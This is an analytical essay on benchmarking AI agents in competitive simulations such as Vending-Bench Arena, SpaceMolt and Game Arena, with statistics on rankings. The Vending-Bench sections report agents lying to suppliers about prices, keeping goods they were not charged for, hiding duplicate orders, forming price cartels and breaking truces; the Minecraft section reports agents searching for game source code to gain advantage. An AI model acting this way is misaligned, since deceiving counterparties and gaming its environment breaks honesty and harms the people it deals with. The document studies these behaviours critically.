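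Some of the simulated suppliers are dishonest, quoting unreasonable prices or offering one deal and delivering another, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. The score is the year-end bank balance, so unsold stock doesn't count.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. The pseudonyms are a sensible precaution because a model might otherwise treat a copy of itself, or another model from the same company, differently.

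### The September 2026 results

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each of three new models and four arena games in which the three competed with each other. The last column of the table below shows how much lower each model's arena average was than its solo average.

| Model | Solo average | Arena average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
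| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

GPT-6 Sol led clearly in both versions. It won three of the four arena games, though four games are too few to rule out luck. A solo year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so a tight spending cap would probably have increased GPT-6 Sol's lead.

The other two models swapped places. Grok 4.7 averaged $1,302 more than Opus 5.5 when each played alone, but Opus 5.5 averaged $164 more in the arena. That arena gap, about 2%, is almost certainly meaningless. Andon Labs gives margins of $373 to $2,094 either side of the five-run averages for the ten best models on its solo leaderboard. Averages over four arena games are unlikely to be much more precise, so the two models effectively tied for second place. Their solo gap could also be partly chance.

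Opus 5.5 lost a smaller share of its income to competition than the other models did. It might cope better with rivals, but its drop was only $1,141, and if each average is uncertain by about $1,000, the difference between two of them is uncertain by about $1,400. Opus 5.5 may also have had less to lose. If rivals mainly take away the most profitable sales, the model that made the most such sales when running alone will suffer the largest drop.

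The July round had a similar reversal at the top. Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in solo runs and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. TechFeed reports that in the arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. The $400 gap between the first two is again small, but Opus 5 had led by more than $1,500 in solo runs.

Some news coverage confused the solo and competitive versions. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average in the competition, although that was its solo result. TechFeed quotes another outlet's headline that Opus 5 colluded with its rivals to win. Opus 5 did collude in the competition, but it came second there; it came first in the solo version.

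### Lies to suppliers

The final balance doesn't show how an agent made its money, so Andon Labs also read the agents' emails, notes and private reasoning. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, all three September models lied to suppliers.

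In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, cutting the cost of each soda by 26%. In another run, Opus 5.5 took about a fifth off each price it had really paid and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also said it had dealt with the distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

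Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler was charging $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. It also wrote in its notes that its policy was not to tell suppliers when they had sent the same order twice. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

These lies helped in individual deals, but a model can do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest solo average of any model, $15,515. Opus 5.5, which did lie, made the least of the three September models. Astra may be better at the rest of the job, so the comparison doesn't show how much Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol gained by lying.

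Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't show this either, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and also performed worse, but this doesn't establish that honesty cost it money. Opus 5.5 stopped joining price cartels and earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5. Avoiding cartels can't explain that gap, because it was measured in solo runs, where neither model had anyone to form a cartel with.

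### Price agreements and broken truces

Agents can deceive a simulated supplier in either version, but they can only fix prices when they have rivals. In an early arena game, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion when it played Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, so that the competitor would depend on it for stock and Fable 5 could influence the competitor's prices.

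The July round shows why such agreements are unstable. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

In a simple model of what a one-cent price difference can be worth, 90 customers a day always buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal.

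| Prices | Daily profit of the agent that proposed the floor | Daily profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 | $19.50 |
| The proposer charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 | $0 |
| All charge $1.60 after a price war | 30 × $0.10 = $3.00 | $3.00 |

The proposer almost triples its profit by undercutting the others while they keep to the agreement. If they cut their prices in response, all the agents end up far worse off than before. Real customers are less sensitive to a single cent, but the incentive to undercut is the same. A year-long season gives the agents time to retaliate, rebuild trust and break it again, which a solo run can't test.

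Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces over those games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Even so, it did not finish first. At one point, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels.

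Two months later, by contrast, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its four arena games and rejected it every time. But those games had different rivals, and a model that receives fewer offers to collude has fewer chances to accept one. Opus 5.5's stated reasons for refusing are therefore better evidence of a real change than the absence of cartels. To confirm the change, Andon Labs could put Opus 5.5 in a game with Opus 5 or Fable 5, both of which proposed cartels to others.

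### Should the money count?

One answer is that dishonest income should count, because the agents did what they were told. The Vending-Bench 2 instructions say that each agent will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance at the end of the year. The simulated suppliers also try to trick the agents, and every agent has the same opportunities. Poker players keep the chips they win by bluffing. Excluding dishonest income would also require a judge to find every lie, which would favour agents whose lies are harder to detect.

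The other answer is that the models earn some of this money only because the simulation leaves out the consequences. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and a real supplier might check a quote or stop dealing with a customer who lied. In the July round, agents could report misconduct to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action. A company using one of these models could not count on keeping the same profits. Counting the money also makes an honest model look less capable than a dishonest one that runs the business equally well.

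Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the shared arena than in solo runs, and that the models knew they were in a simulation. An agent may therefore have treated a lie as a move in a game. That makes it harder to predict what the agent would do in a real business, but it doesn't make the simulated profit more realistic.

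An agent's balance should stand as its result in the game, since changing the rules afterwards would be unfair to agents that followed them. But evaluators who use the balance to judge which model can run a business should also look at a record of the agent's conduct, and should give little weight to a high balance that depended on cartels.

Evaluators can't correct the score by subtracting the dishonest income. An agent that saves 35 cents on each of its first 1,000 sodas has an extra $350, which it can spend on more stock or use to survive a price war, and this changes its rivals' results too. To measure how much each model's score depends on breaking the rules, the organiser would have to run new seasons in which the instructions forbid lying and price-fixing, or in which suppliers check quotes and cartels risk a fine, and compare them with the original seasons. This will matter more in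 contests such as Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AIs compete to make the most profit in the real world.

### Teams of Claude and GPT agents

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena each compete for themselves, but Y Combinator, a startup investor, tested teams. In October 2026 it published a series of experiments with Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents. The series included the 50 GPT agents that tried to found a civilisation in Minecraft, as well as contests between teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agents in two games.

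A GPT team and a Claude team, each with ten agents, played Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team defends a bed and tries to destroy its opponents'. Players who die can return only while their team's bed survives. *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, reports that the GPT team attacked more and used more complex tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended. It gives no score for the contest.

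In at least part of the Bed Wars test, a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, which they need to do to reach a protected bed. GPT agents worked out what was wrong and told their teammates how to get around it, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. Working around a broken tool is a useful ability, and someone choosing an agent might care about it more than about skill at Bed Wars. But the fault makes the contest a poor test of tactics, because a team that can't break blocks has little choice but to defend. The organiser could fix the tool, repeat the matches and report both sets of results.

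The other game was Mindustry, which combines factory building, tower defence and real-time strategy. GPT won six of the seven matches, but two equally good teams would produce a result at least this one-sided about one time in eight. Having 50 agents on each side doesn't make the evidence stronger, because all the agents on a side win or lose together.

The GPT and Claude agents also organised themselves differently. GPT agents split the work into small tasks and messaged each other constantly. According to 快科技, Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions by consensus. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a ZDNet report, adds that Claude agents wrote to each other more formally and that GPT agents looked for the games' source code to gain an advantage.

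The researchers concluded that swarm-like cooperation wins more consistently in games that require fast reactions. This is plausible, since an agent that waits for a group decision may miss its chance to act. But the two teams differed in both model and organisation, so we can't tell from the seven games which of these mattered. Claude might have lost however its agents were organised, even to GPT agents with a leader. The researchers could test this by telling Claude agents to divide up their work as the GPT agents did.

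The GPT agents do not always work as a swarm or play aggressively. In the civilisation experiment, they formed a hierarchy based on the order of names in a directory, and an agent called Ada led because her name came first, according to Y Combinator. After 22 of the run's 34 deaths occurred on the first night, the agents abandoned ambitious projects and stayed in their shelters, even though a dead agent came straight back and lost only the items it was carrying. GPT-6.1 Sol played more aggressively in the other Minecraft game, perhaps because it had an enemy team to beat there.

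Y Combinator and Olam Labs have released the agents and the test environments. They suggest varying the size of the teams and the proportion of each model in them. Mixed teams would be particularly useful for comparing models, because they would show whether a few GPT agents can change how a mostly Claude team works, and whether the team wins more often when they do.

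## Open worlds where people enter their own agents

Andon Labs and Y Combinator chose every model in their contests and set the agents up themselves. In an open world, the organiser controls only the game, so a ranking by model name also reflects the software, coaching and spending of the people who enter the agents.

### How SpaceMolt works

The best-documented open world is SpaceMolt, a free, text-based space game that opened on January 31, 2026 and runs around the clock. Agents mine, trade, craft, fight and form factions across about 500 star systems. Most connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI programs to outside tools. In each ten-second tick, an agent can take one action that changes the game world, or up to 8,640 a day.

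SpaceMolt describes humans as "observers and coaches". Its instructions direct a new agent to ask its human one question, about their preferred style of play. The agent then reads a guide to that style, which lists the ships to buy and the skills to train, and does everything else itself. But the game's creator, Ian Langworth, wrote in the launch post, *SpaceMolt*, that the operator can interrupt and redirect the agent at any time. Langworth wondered how autonomous agents would differ from micromanaged ones. The game's wealth ranking can't show this difference, because each operator decides how much to coach.

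Operators can also choose very different software. SpaceMolt's *Game Clients* lists Ralph, which only gives a coding agent the same prompt repeatedly, and Gantry. Gantry adds combined commands for mining in batches or selling several goods at once, and helps a fleet coordinate. Another client lets people play themselves. An account near the top of the ranking could therefore belong to a model, a script or a person.

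SpaceMolt has a separate project for comparing models, called SMBench. In February, SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) announced plans for the benchmark, which would use the game to measure economic, combat, exploration, social and strategic abilities. The post called a game like this "essentially contamination-proof", which is too strong because strategy guides for the game are published. SpaceMolt has since opened a public code repository for SMBench, but none of the 24 posts listed in its *Dispatches from the Void* announces results.

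### Three operators

An operator who goes by Brocktree ran about 200 agents, according to the July instalment of SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026). About 160 of them mined and 40 carried cargo, and every item passed through one account that never left its station. Brocktree made all the decisions. He had tried several times to hand the planning to an AI agent, but managing so many ships almost always overwhelmed it.

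Brocktree's advice to newcomers is that "scripts are cheaper than tokens". If 200 agents each called a model on every tick, they would make about 1.7 million calls a day. Even at a tenth of a cent per call, that would cost about $1,700 a day.

The June instalment of SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026) describes CoinAnole, who traded with only two ships. One, a scout, visited both ends of a possible trade to check the prices, because a market that seemed to offer 100 items at one credit each might have only one at that price. The other, a hauler, then moved the goods. A script did nearly all of this, and an AI agent stepped in only when the script crashed or stalled.

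In a later case, one of SpaceMolt's developers told a single Claude Opus 5.5 session to build and run a fleet of 154 ships without human control. SpaceMolt reports that the model wrote the code, flew every ship and reached eighth place in the wealth ranking. This is good evidence that a model can run a large fleet on its own, but weaker evidence about how Opus 5.5 compares with other models, because the developer had inside knowledge of the game and may have set the task up unusually well.

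Brocktree also used Claude almost exclusively, but his agents could not take over the planning, possibly because the models he had tried were less capable than Opus 5.5. But when SpaceMolt asked whether his AI had ever surprised him with a clever idea, he said no and blamed himself, since other operators had done better.

### What else affects a model's rank

An operator's skill can be hard to separate from the model's because it ends up in the agent's tools. One operator, CoinAnole, started with a simple travel script, made it reliable and only then added trading. When the agent struggled, CoinAnole asked it what would make the task easier and built that. Another operator using the same model might never have asked or built those tools.

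An operator's attention matters even when the operator gives no advice. An agent that crashes at midnight and isn't restarted until eight in the morning loses 2,880 ticks, a third of the day.

Developers who spend more can run more agents and give them more reasoning, but outsiders can't measure that spending reliably. The Hugging Face community article *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes Ante, an open arena where developers' agents compete for rewards. At list prices, some agents seemed to spend more on computing than they could win. But their operators may have had fixed-price subscriptions or run their own models, so one more game might have cost them almost nothing.

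An operator with many agents also gets more chances at first place. If one person owns 200 of 300 equally good accounts, they have a two-in-three chance of owning the winner. SpaceMolt's agents can give each other credits, goods and ships, so one account's wealth may come from the work of many agents.

A large fleet also affects everyone else's results, because the opponent pool can change a great deal when its operator quits. When an operator with more than 100 accounts quit in spring 2026, the number of events in the game fell by 56% overnight, according to SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026). The drop suggests that a few operators accounted for much of the activity, even though the game had more than 4,700 registered players at the time.

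The start date matters because wealth compounds. Suppose an agent starts with 400 credits and its wealth grows by 2% a day. After 120 days it has about 4,310 credits. A better agent starts 60 days after the first with the same amount, and its wealth grows by 3% a day. It has only about 2,360 credits when the first agent has 4,310, and would need about 122 days from its own start to catch up.

SpaceMolt's top 10% of players held 89% of all wealth in April, up from 83% a month earlier. SpaceMolt attributes this concentration to early starters compounding their advantages. A wave of new accounts with only starter money could also explain part of the rise, because when the total number of players grows, the top 10% includes more of the older, richer accounts.

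Comparing agents at the same age would remove the head start, but they would still have played under different rules. SpaceMolt has had 1,465 releases, according to its *Patch Notes*. Early agents also had more trouble connecting. Langworth found that many models at first failed to log in because they mistook the game's password for another kind of credential.

The reported model name can be wrong. Operators in Ante report which models their agents use, and Hugging Face says some reports did not match estimates based on the agents' speed and behaviour. Those estimates are uncertain, since different models can play alike. When an account called Gemini_CLI_Pilot_v1 joined SpaceMolt, the developers didn't know whether Google or someone else was running it.

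### When strong operators choose strong models

Experienced operators probably follow new releases closely and move to whichever model has the best reputation, so that model gets credit for their skill. If operators chose their models at random, differences in skill would add noise but would not favour any model on average.

In this invented example, model B scores five points higher than model A with either kind of operator, but most experienced operators chose A.

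| Invented scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with an experienced operator | 80 | 85 |
| Average with a beginner | 50 | 55 |
| Share of operators who are experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Average on the leaderboard | 74 | 61 |

A's average is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74, and B's is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 55 = 61, so A leads by 13 points even though it is the worse model. More entries would not help if operators kept choosing in the same way, because the averages would just get closer to 74 and 61.

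An organiser who knew which operators were experienced could compare the models separately among experienced and inexperienced operators and find model B's real lead. But there is no standard test of operator skill, and an operator's past results also depend on the models they used.

### Eight models with one operator

The Null Epoch, an online game from Firespawn Studios, is also open to anyone's agents, and its world advances once a minute. But in one ten-day run, a developer from the studio operated all the agents, using eight open-weight models (ones anyone can download). The run produced a public dataset of about 93,000 events.

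*Open-weight LLMs tested as agents in 10-day MMO simulation*, PulseAugur's AI-generated summary of the developer's post, reports that two small Mistral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, kept track of their situation and goals surprisingly well and beat larger models in some respects. The much larger Qwen3 235B worked out how to profit from price differences and became rich.

Because one operator ran all the models, differences in their results can't come from a more skilled person having chosen one of them. The developer could still have written prompts that suited some models better than others. The small models did well, but it isn't clear from the results why size mattered less than one might expect. Context management may be one reason, since a harness that keeps a short, clear record of the game might help a small model more than a large one. The developer could check this by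 testing a small and a large model, each with the same two memory settings.

The 93,000 events show in detail what the agents did, but they all come from one run, so they count as roughly one observation when comparing the models.

### Divisions and logs

An organiser who wants to keep entry open can at least separate entrants who play under very different conditions. One division could be for single agents that receive no human help after the start, another for coached agents and a third for fleets of agents, each with its own budget. ClashAI, a site for live contests between models, advertises a strict version of this, with equal computing power and locked configurations.

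The divisions are hard to enforce. SpaceMolt requires a registration code from the operator's website account, so it could rank operators instead of individual agents, but a person might open several accounts. A spending limit is even harder to check when operators pay their model providers directly. Splitting 30 entrants into six divisions would also leave about five in each, too few for a useful comparison of models.

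Operators could publish a timestamped log of every message to their agent and every change to its prompts or code. Readers could then see how much of the work was human, for example whether a profitable trade route came from the model or from the person watching it. But the game server receives only commands, so the organiser can't use its records to check whether an operator made an important decision in a private chat and left it out of the log. The organiser could instead run the agents on its own computers and record everything that reaches them, though operators would lose some of the freedom that makes an open world interesting.

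The organiser can also standardise the instructions. *jy-crpg-bench*, a role-playing benchmark with a public leaderboard, gives every entrant the same prompt. Under it, the model must keep playing whatever happens and may not look up walkthroughs or restart. The entrant still fills in the model's name.

### Sharing out the operators

A better way to compare two models is to have the same operators run both. Suppose operators' skill varies with a standard deviation of σ_o points, and repeated runs by the same operator vary with a standard deviation of σ_r. If n operators run model A and n different operators run model B, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

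SE = √[2(σ_o² + σ_r²) / n]

If the same n operators run both models, their skill cancels out:

SE = √[2σ_r² / n]

With σ_o = 20, σ_r = 10 and n = 10, the standard error is 10 points with separate operators and about 4.5 with shared ones. To get 4.5 points with separate operators, the organiser would need 50 operators per model, or 100 in all.

This calculation assumes that runs don't affect each other and that each operator helps both models equally. Someone who has spent six months building tools for Claude will probably get less out of GPT at first. The two-by-two design measures this kind of interaction. Operators also learn from their first run, so half should start with A and half with B.

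If operators have time for only one model each, the organiser can assign it at random. Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, does something similar with ordinary work. People bring their own tasks to its Agent Arena, which randomly selects the main model for each session, so skilled users are no more likely than beginners to get the strongest model. Arena then estimates how much better or worse sessions go with each model than with a random mix of all of them.

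Random assignment removes the bias from operators' choices, but a small sample can still give a misleading result. Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, whereas a game with 20 committed operators could assign only ten to each of two models, which gives the standard error of 10 points in the example above. The bias also returns if only the unusually keen operators stay with the less popular model. The organiser should count those who quit and compare everyone by the model they were assigned.

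A random draw may also be unpopular with operators who entered to use their favourite model. The organiser could run a small contest with randomly assigned models to compare them, alongside the open contest, which would show what people can achieve when they choose for themselves.

In a restart, everyone begins a new season at the same time with the same money. This removes early starters' accumulated wealth and lets the organiser keep the rules fixed until the season ends, but experienced operators still have their scripts and their knowledge of the game. Restarts also prevent anyone from studying what happens over many months, so a game might keep its permanent world and run separate, shorter seasons to compare models.

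### Changing the rules during play

An open world also lets an organiser test how agents cope when something they rely on stops working. Ante does this by occasionally changing the wording and encoding of the hints it gives to competing agents, while keeping the task and rules the same. An agent that can work out what a hint means should cope, while one that has learned to match particular hints to particular answers should suddenly do worse.

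Hugging Face reports that some of the agents that had decoded hints best did worse immediately after the hints changed. Agents that didn't seem to use the hints were barely affected. They serve as a comparison group because a general problem, such as a slow server, would probably have hurt them too. For example, if the success rate fell from 70% to 40% for hint users and from 35% to 33% for the others, the change in hints would account for about 28 points of the 30-point drop.

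Average performance recovered over the next few hours, but this doesn't show that the models worked out the new hints. An agent might have worked them out during play or saved them to its memory. Its operator might have noticed the drop and rewritten the prompt or code, or copied a solution from someone else.

SpaceMolt's updates pose the same problem. The fleet of more than 100 accounts, which later quit, switched to fighting other players for experience points after the developers patched one of its tactics, according to SpaceMolt. The fleet adapted, but the agents may have had no part in the decision. The update that replaced 139 skills with 29 would also be hard to use as a test, because the developers rebalanced every ship in the same month.

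To separate the model's adaptation from the operator's, an organiser could randomly choose half the agents and lock their prompts and code for a day after an unannounced change to the game. The locked agents could still write their own notes and programs, but their operators could not contact them. Suppose both groups fall from 70 points to 40, and a day later the locked agents are back at 50 and the others at 68. The locked agents recovered about 10 points without help, and operator access added about 18. The locked agents would have to run where the organiser can enforce the lock. They also could not share a chat channel or a market with the others, because they might copy a solution that another agent's operator had found.

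## Turning results into a ranking

A ranking reduces a contest to one ordering of the agents. Whether a repeat of the contest would produce the same order depends on how many independent results the ranking is based on, and on whether a single number can describe how well an agent plays.

### How much evidence a season gives

A shared season counts as roughly one observation, so the 91 pairs of agents in a 14-agent season are not 91 independent matches. If one agent corners the ore supply on the first day, that alone may put it above all 13 others.

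A handful of seasons is still weak evidence. If three equally good models play four games, each has a 1/3 chance of winning any one of them. The chance that a given model wins at least three is

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 8/81 + 1/81 = 1/9

GPT-6 Sol won three out of four games in Vending-Bench Arena, but if three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three out of four a third of the time. Each model has a 1/9 chance of doing so, and two models can't both do it, so the chance that one does is 3 × 1/9, or 1/3. Nine wins out of 12 is the same share but much better evidence, because with three equal models, one would win at least that many only about 1.2% of the time.

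Scores carry more information than wins, since they also show by how much an agent won. In four invented seasons of the space trading game, agent A finishes 900, 700 and 300 credits ahead of B and once 300 behind. Its average lead is 400 credits, and the leads have a standard deviation, s, of 529. The standard error of the average over n seasons is

SE = s / √n = 529 / √4 ≈ 265

With only four seasons, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors to either side, so A's true lead could be anything from −440 to 1,240 credits. If 16 seasons had the same average and spread, the interval would be about 120 to 680, and A would be clearly ahead. Taking the difference within each season first helps because a season with rich ore deposits raises both agents' scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that effect.

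A single season gives no estimate of s. ASIWorld's top five agents finished within four points of each other, and one season isn't enough to tell whether four points is a large difference.

### Bradley–Terry and the Elo scale

When agents play many short matches, organisers usually turn the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player i a strength γᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

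P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in three matches out of four. To put strengths on the Elo scale, the organiser takes a logarithm:

R = 400 × log₁₀ γ

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A lead of 100 points then means an expected score of about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%.

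The model can compare players who have never met. If A wins 15 of 20 matches against B, and B wins 15 of 20 against C, then A is three times as strong as B, and B three times as strong as C. Their ratings are about 382, 191 and 0, and the model predicts A would beat C 90% of the time.

If A and C then play 20 matches and A wins only 14, no set of three strengths fits all the results. The method therefore uses the strengths that make the observed results most likely, which give ratings of about 230, 115 and 0 for A, B and C. These ratings correctly predict A's total of 29 wins, but they predict a score of 66% against B instead of the actual 75%, and 79% against C instead of 70%.

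Some online gaming platforms instead update ratings after every game. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) gives the rule, with every player starting at 1200:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (actual score − expected score)

Under this rule, the order of the results affects the ratings. If two new players each win one game against the other, the player who won first ends on 1198.5 and the player who won second on 1201.5. Recent games should count more for a person who is improving, but a fixed version of a model doesn't improve between matches, so Plomecka and colleagues, who run the ratings for Game Arena, fit the ratings to all the matches at once.

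### Games with many players

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to games with more than two players. If the players have skills λ, the chance that player i wins is

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

where the sum covers everyone in the game. With four players of skill 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first wins 4/8 of the time, the second 2/8 and the others 1/8 each. To get the chance of a complete finishing order, the organiser removes the winner and repeats the calculation for the players who are left. The chance that these four finish in the order listed is 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

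In this model, the first player is always twice as likely to win as the second, whoever else is playing. That is a strong assumption for a game with trade and combat. In the earlier trading example, A finished ahead of B among peaceful rivals but behind B when a third agent raided cargo ships. No pair of fixed skills can produce both results.

An organiser can also split the result of a game with many players into pairwise results. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for three-player strategy board games. An agent's score for a match is the share of opponents it finished above, so first place scores 100%, second 50% and third 0%. The three pairwise results of a match depend on each other, so Zhang and colleagues calculate uncertainty using the whole match as the unit.

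Twelve agent configurations played 480 matches across ten games, each playing 120. The top two configurations were GPT-5.6 Sol in two different harnesses, which scored 75.6% and 75.4%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.6 to 9.3 points, so even after 120 matches each, the difference was uncertain by about nine points either way.

### Agent Island's 999 games

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) applies Plackett–Luce to a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, the remaining players talk in private pairs, make speeches to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who survives by betraying others may lose the votes of those they betrayed.

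The dataset covers 999 games and 49 models. Every model starts with an assumed skill of 1, and its results then move the estimate.

| Place | Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 |
| 3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 249 | 69 |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 5 | 2 |
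| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games, while an average player would win one in seven. Its interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's, but Murphy's estimates still imply a 99.8% chance that GPT-5.5 is the better player. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because it is unlikely that the leader's true skill is near the bottom of its interval while the runner-up's is near the top. The order of second and third place has only about a 66% chance of being right.

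GPT-5.4 Pro, in the last row, lost its only game but ranks above 29 other models because one game is too little data to move its estimate far from the starting value.

Voters also favored models from their own company. When the two finalists came from different companies, a voter from one of them was 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to choose that company's finalist (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's it was 3.7 points, which could be chance. The labels were anonymous, so the models may have been responding to a familiar style of argument.

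A bias of this size can decide games. Suppose five voters are each equally likely to choose either finalist. If two of them become 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for the OpenAI finalist, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. An OpenAI model's measured skill therefore depends partly on how many other OpenAI models are in the pool. Murphy acknowledges that this calls into question the scoring model, which assumes that skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. The bias probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both would benefit from the same votes, but it may have widened both models' lead over Claude and Gemini models.

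### How Game Arena ranks 39 models

Game Arena's November 2026 leaderboard is the most carefully tested ranking of this kind. It combines results from ten games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, bargaining, a word-association game, a coin-collecting game and Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's moves.

Plomecka and colleagues reduce every match to a win, draw or loss, because poker chips and checkmates can't be measured on the same scale. They then fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the matches. If a game has N matches, each counts for 1/N, so every game has the same total weight. Without this weighting, poker's 29,932 matches would count more than three times as much as chess's 8,838.

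Recording only who won each match discards the margin of victory, which can change the ranking. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten models at poker by chips won. Grok 4 came third because of very large wins over weak players, although it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents.

To reduce luck, the platform can play each match twice from the same random seed, with the two models swapping places. Swapping matters in games like Dark Hex, where whoever moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games. In poker, the second match repeats the same deals with the cards swapped, so neither model benefits from better hands.

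The intervals come from bootstrapping. A program randomly draws a new set of matches for each pair of models in each game. Each new set is the same size as the original, but some matches appear more than once and others not at all. The program then refits all the ratings. It repeats both steps 500 times, and each model's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its ratings.

Most of the money goes on match-ups whose outcome is still uncertain. A scheduler calculates a confidence, q, that the current order of two models is right. It plays the full number of matches until q reaches 0.95, and above that it keeps only this share of them:

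share kept = 1 − [(q − 0.95) / 0.05]³

At q = 0.98 the share is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and at 0.99 it is 49%. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. In total, the platform ran 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, or 61.7% fewer, at a cost of $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million.

The scheduler had a fault in the two team games: it counted each match as four, so it stopped too early. In the other eight games, it saved 61.9%. Even if every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full allowance, the total saving would still have been 53.3%.

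Plomecka and colleagues tested whether stopping early harms the ranking by replaying an older chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 matches. The scheduler needed 1,462 matches on average and put 98.9% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of matches was spread evenly. However, the scheduler put the tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5% of the replays. The full tournament doesn't show which of the top two was better, because they were only 6.7 points apart, far less than the margin of error.

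### The November leaderboard

The last column gives each model's best and worst place in any single game.

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Places in single games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2–431.6 | 1st to 39th |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3–368.1 | 2nd to 11th |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6–363.5 | 1st to 15th |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1–320.8 | 1st to 18th |
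| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5–290.1 | 1st to 16th |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6–285.2 | 4th to 19th |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Argon by 63 points, which gives it an expected score of about 59% in a match between them. It came first in six games and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where the ratings imply it would score less than 1% against Claude Fable 5.2. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for that game. None of the top three has a poker result, because the poker data ends on October 8.

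The overall scale also makes differences look small. Carbon is 346 points ahead of GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-rated model, which gives Carbon an expected score of 88% against it. In chess alone the gap is almost 1,200 points, and Luna would hardly ever win.

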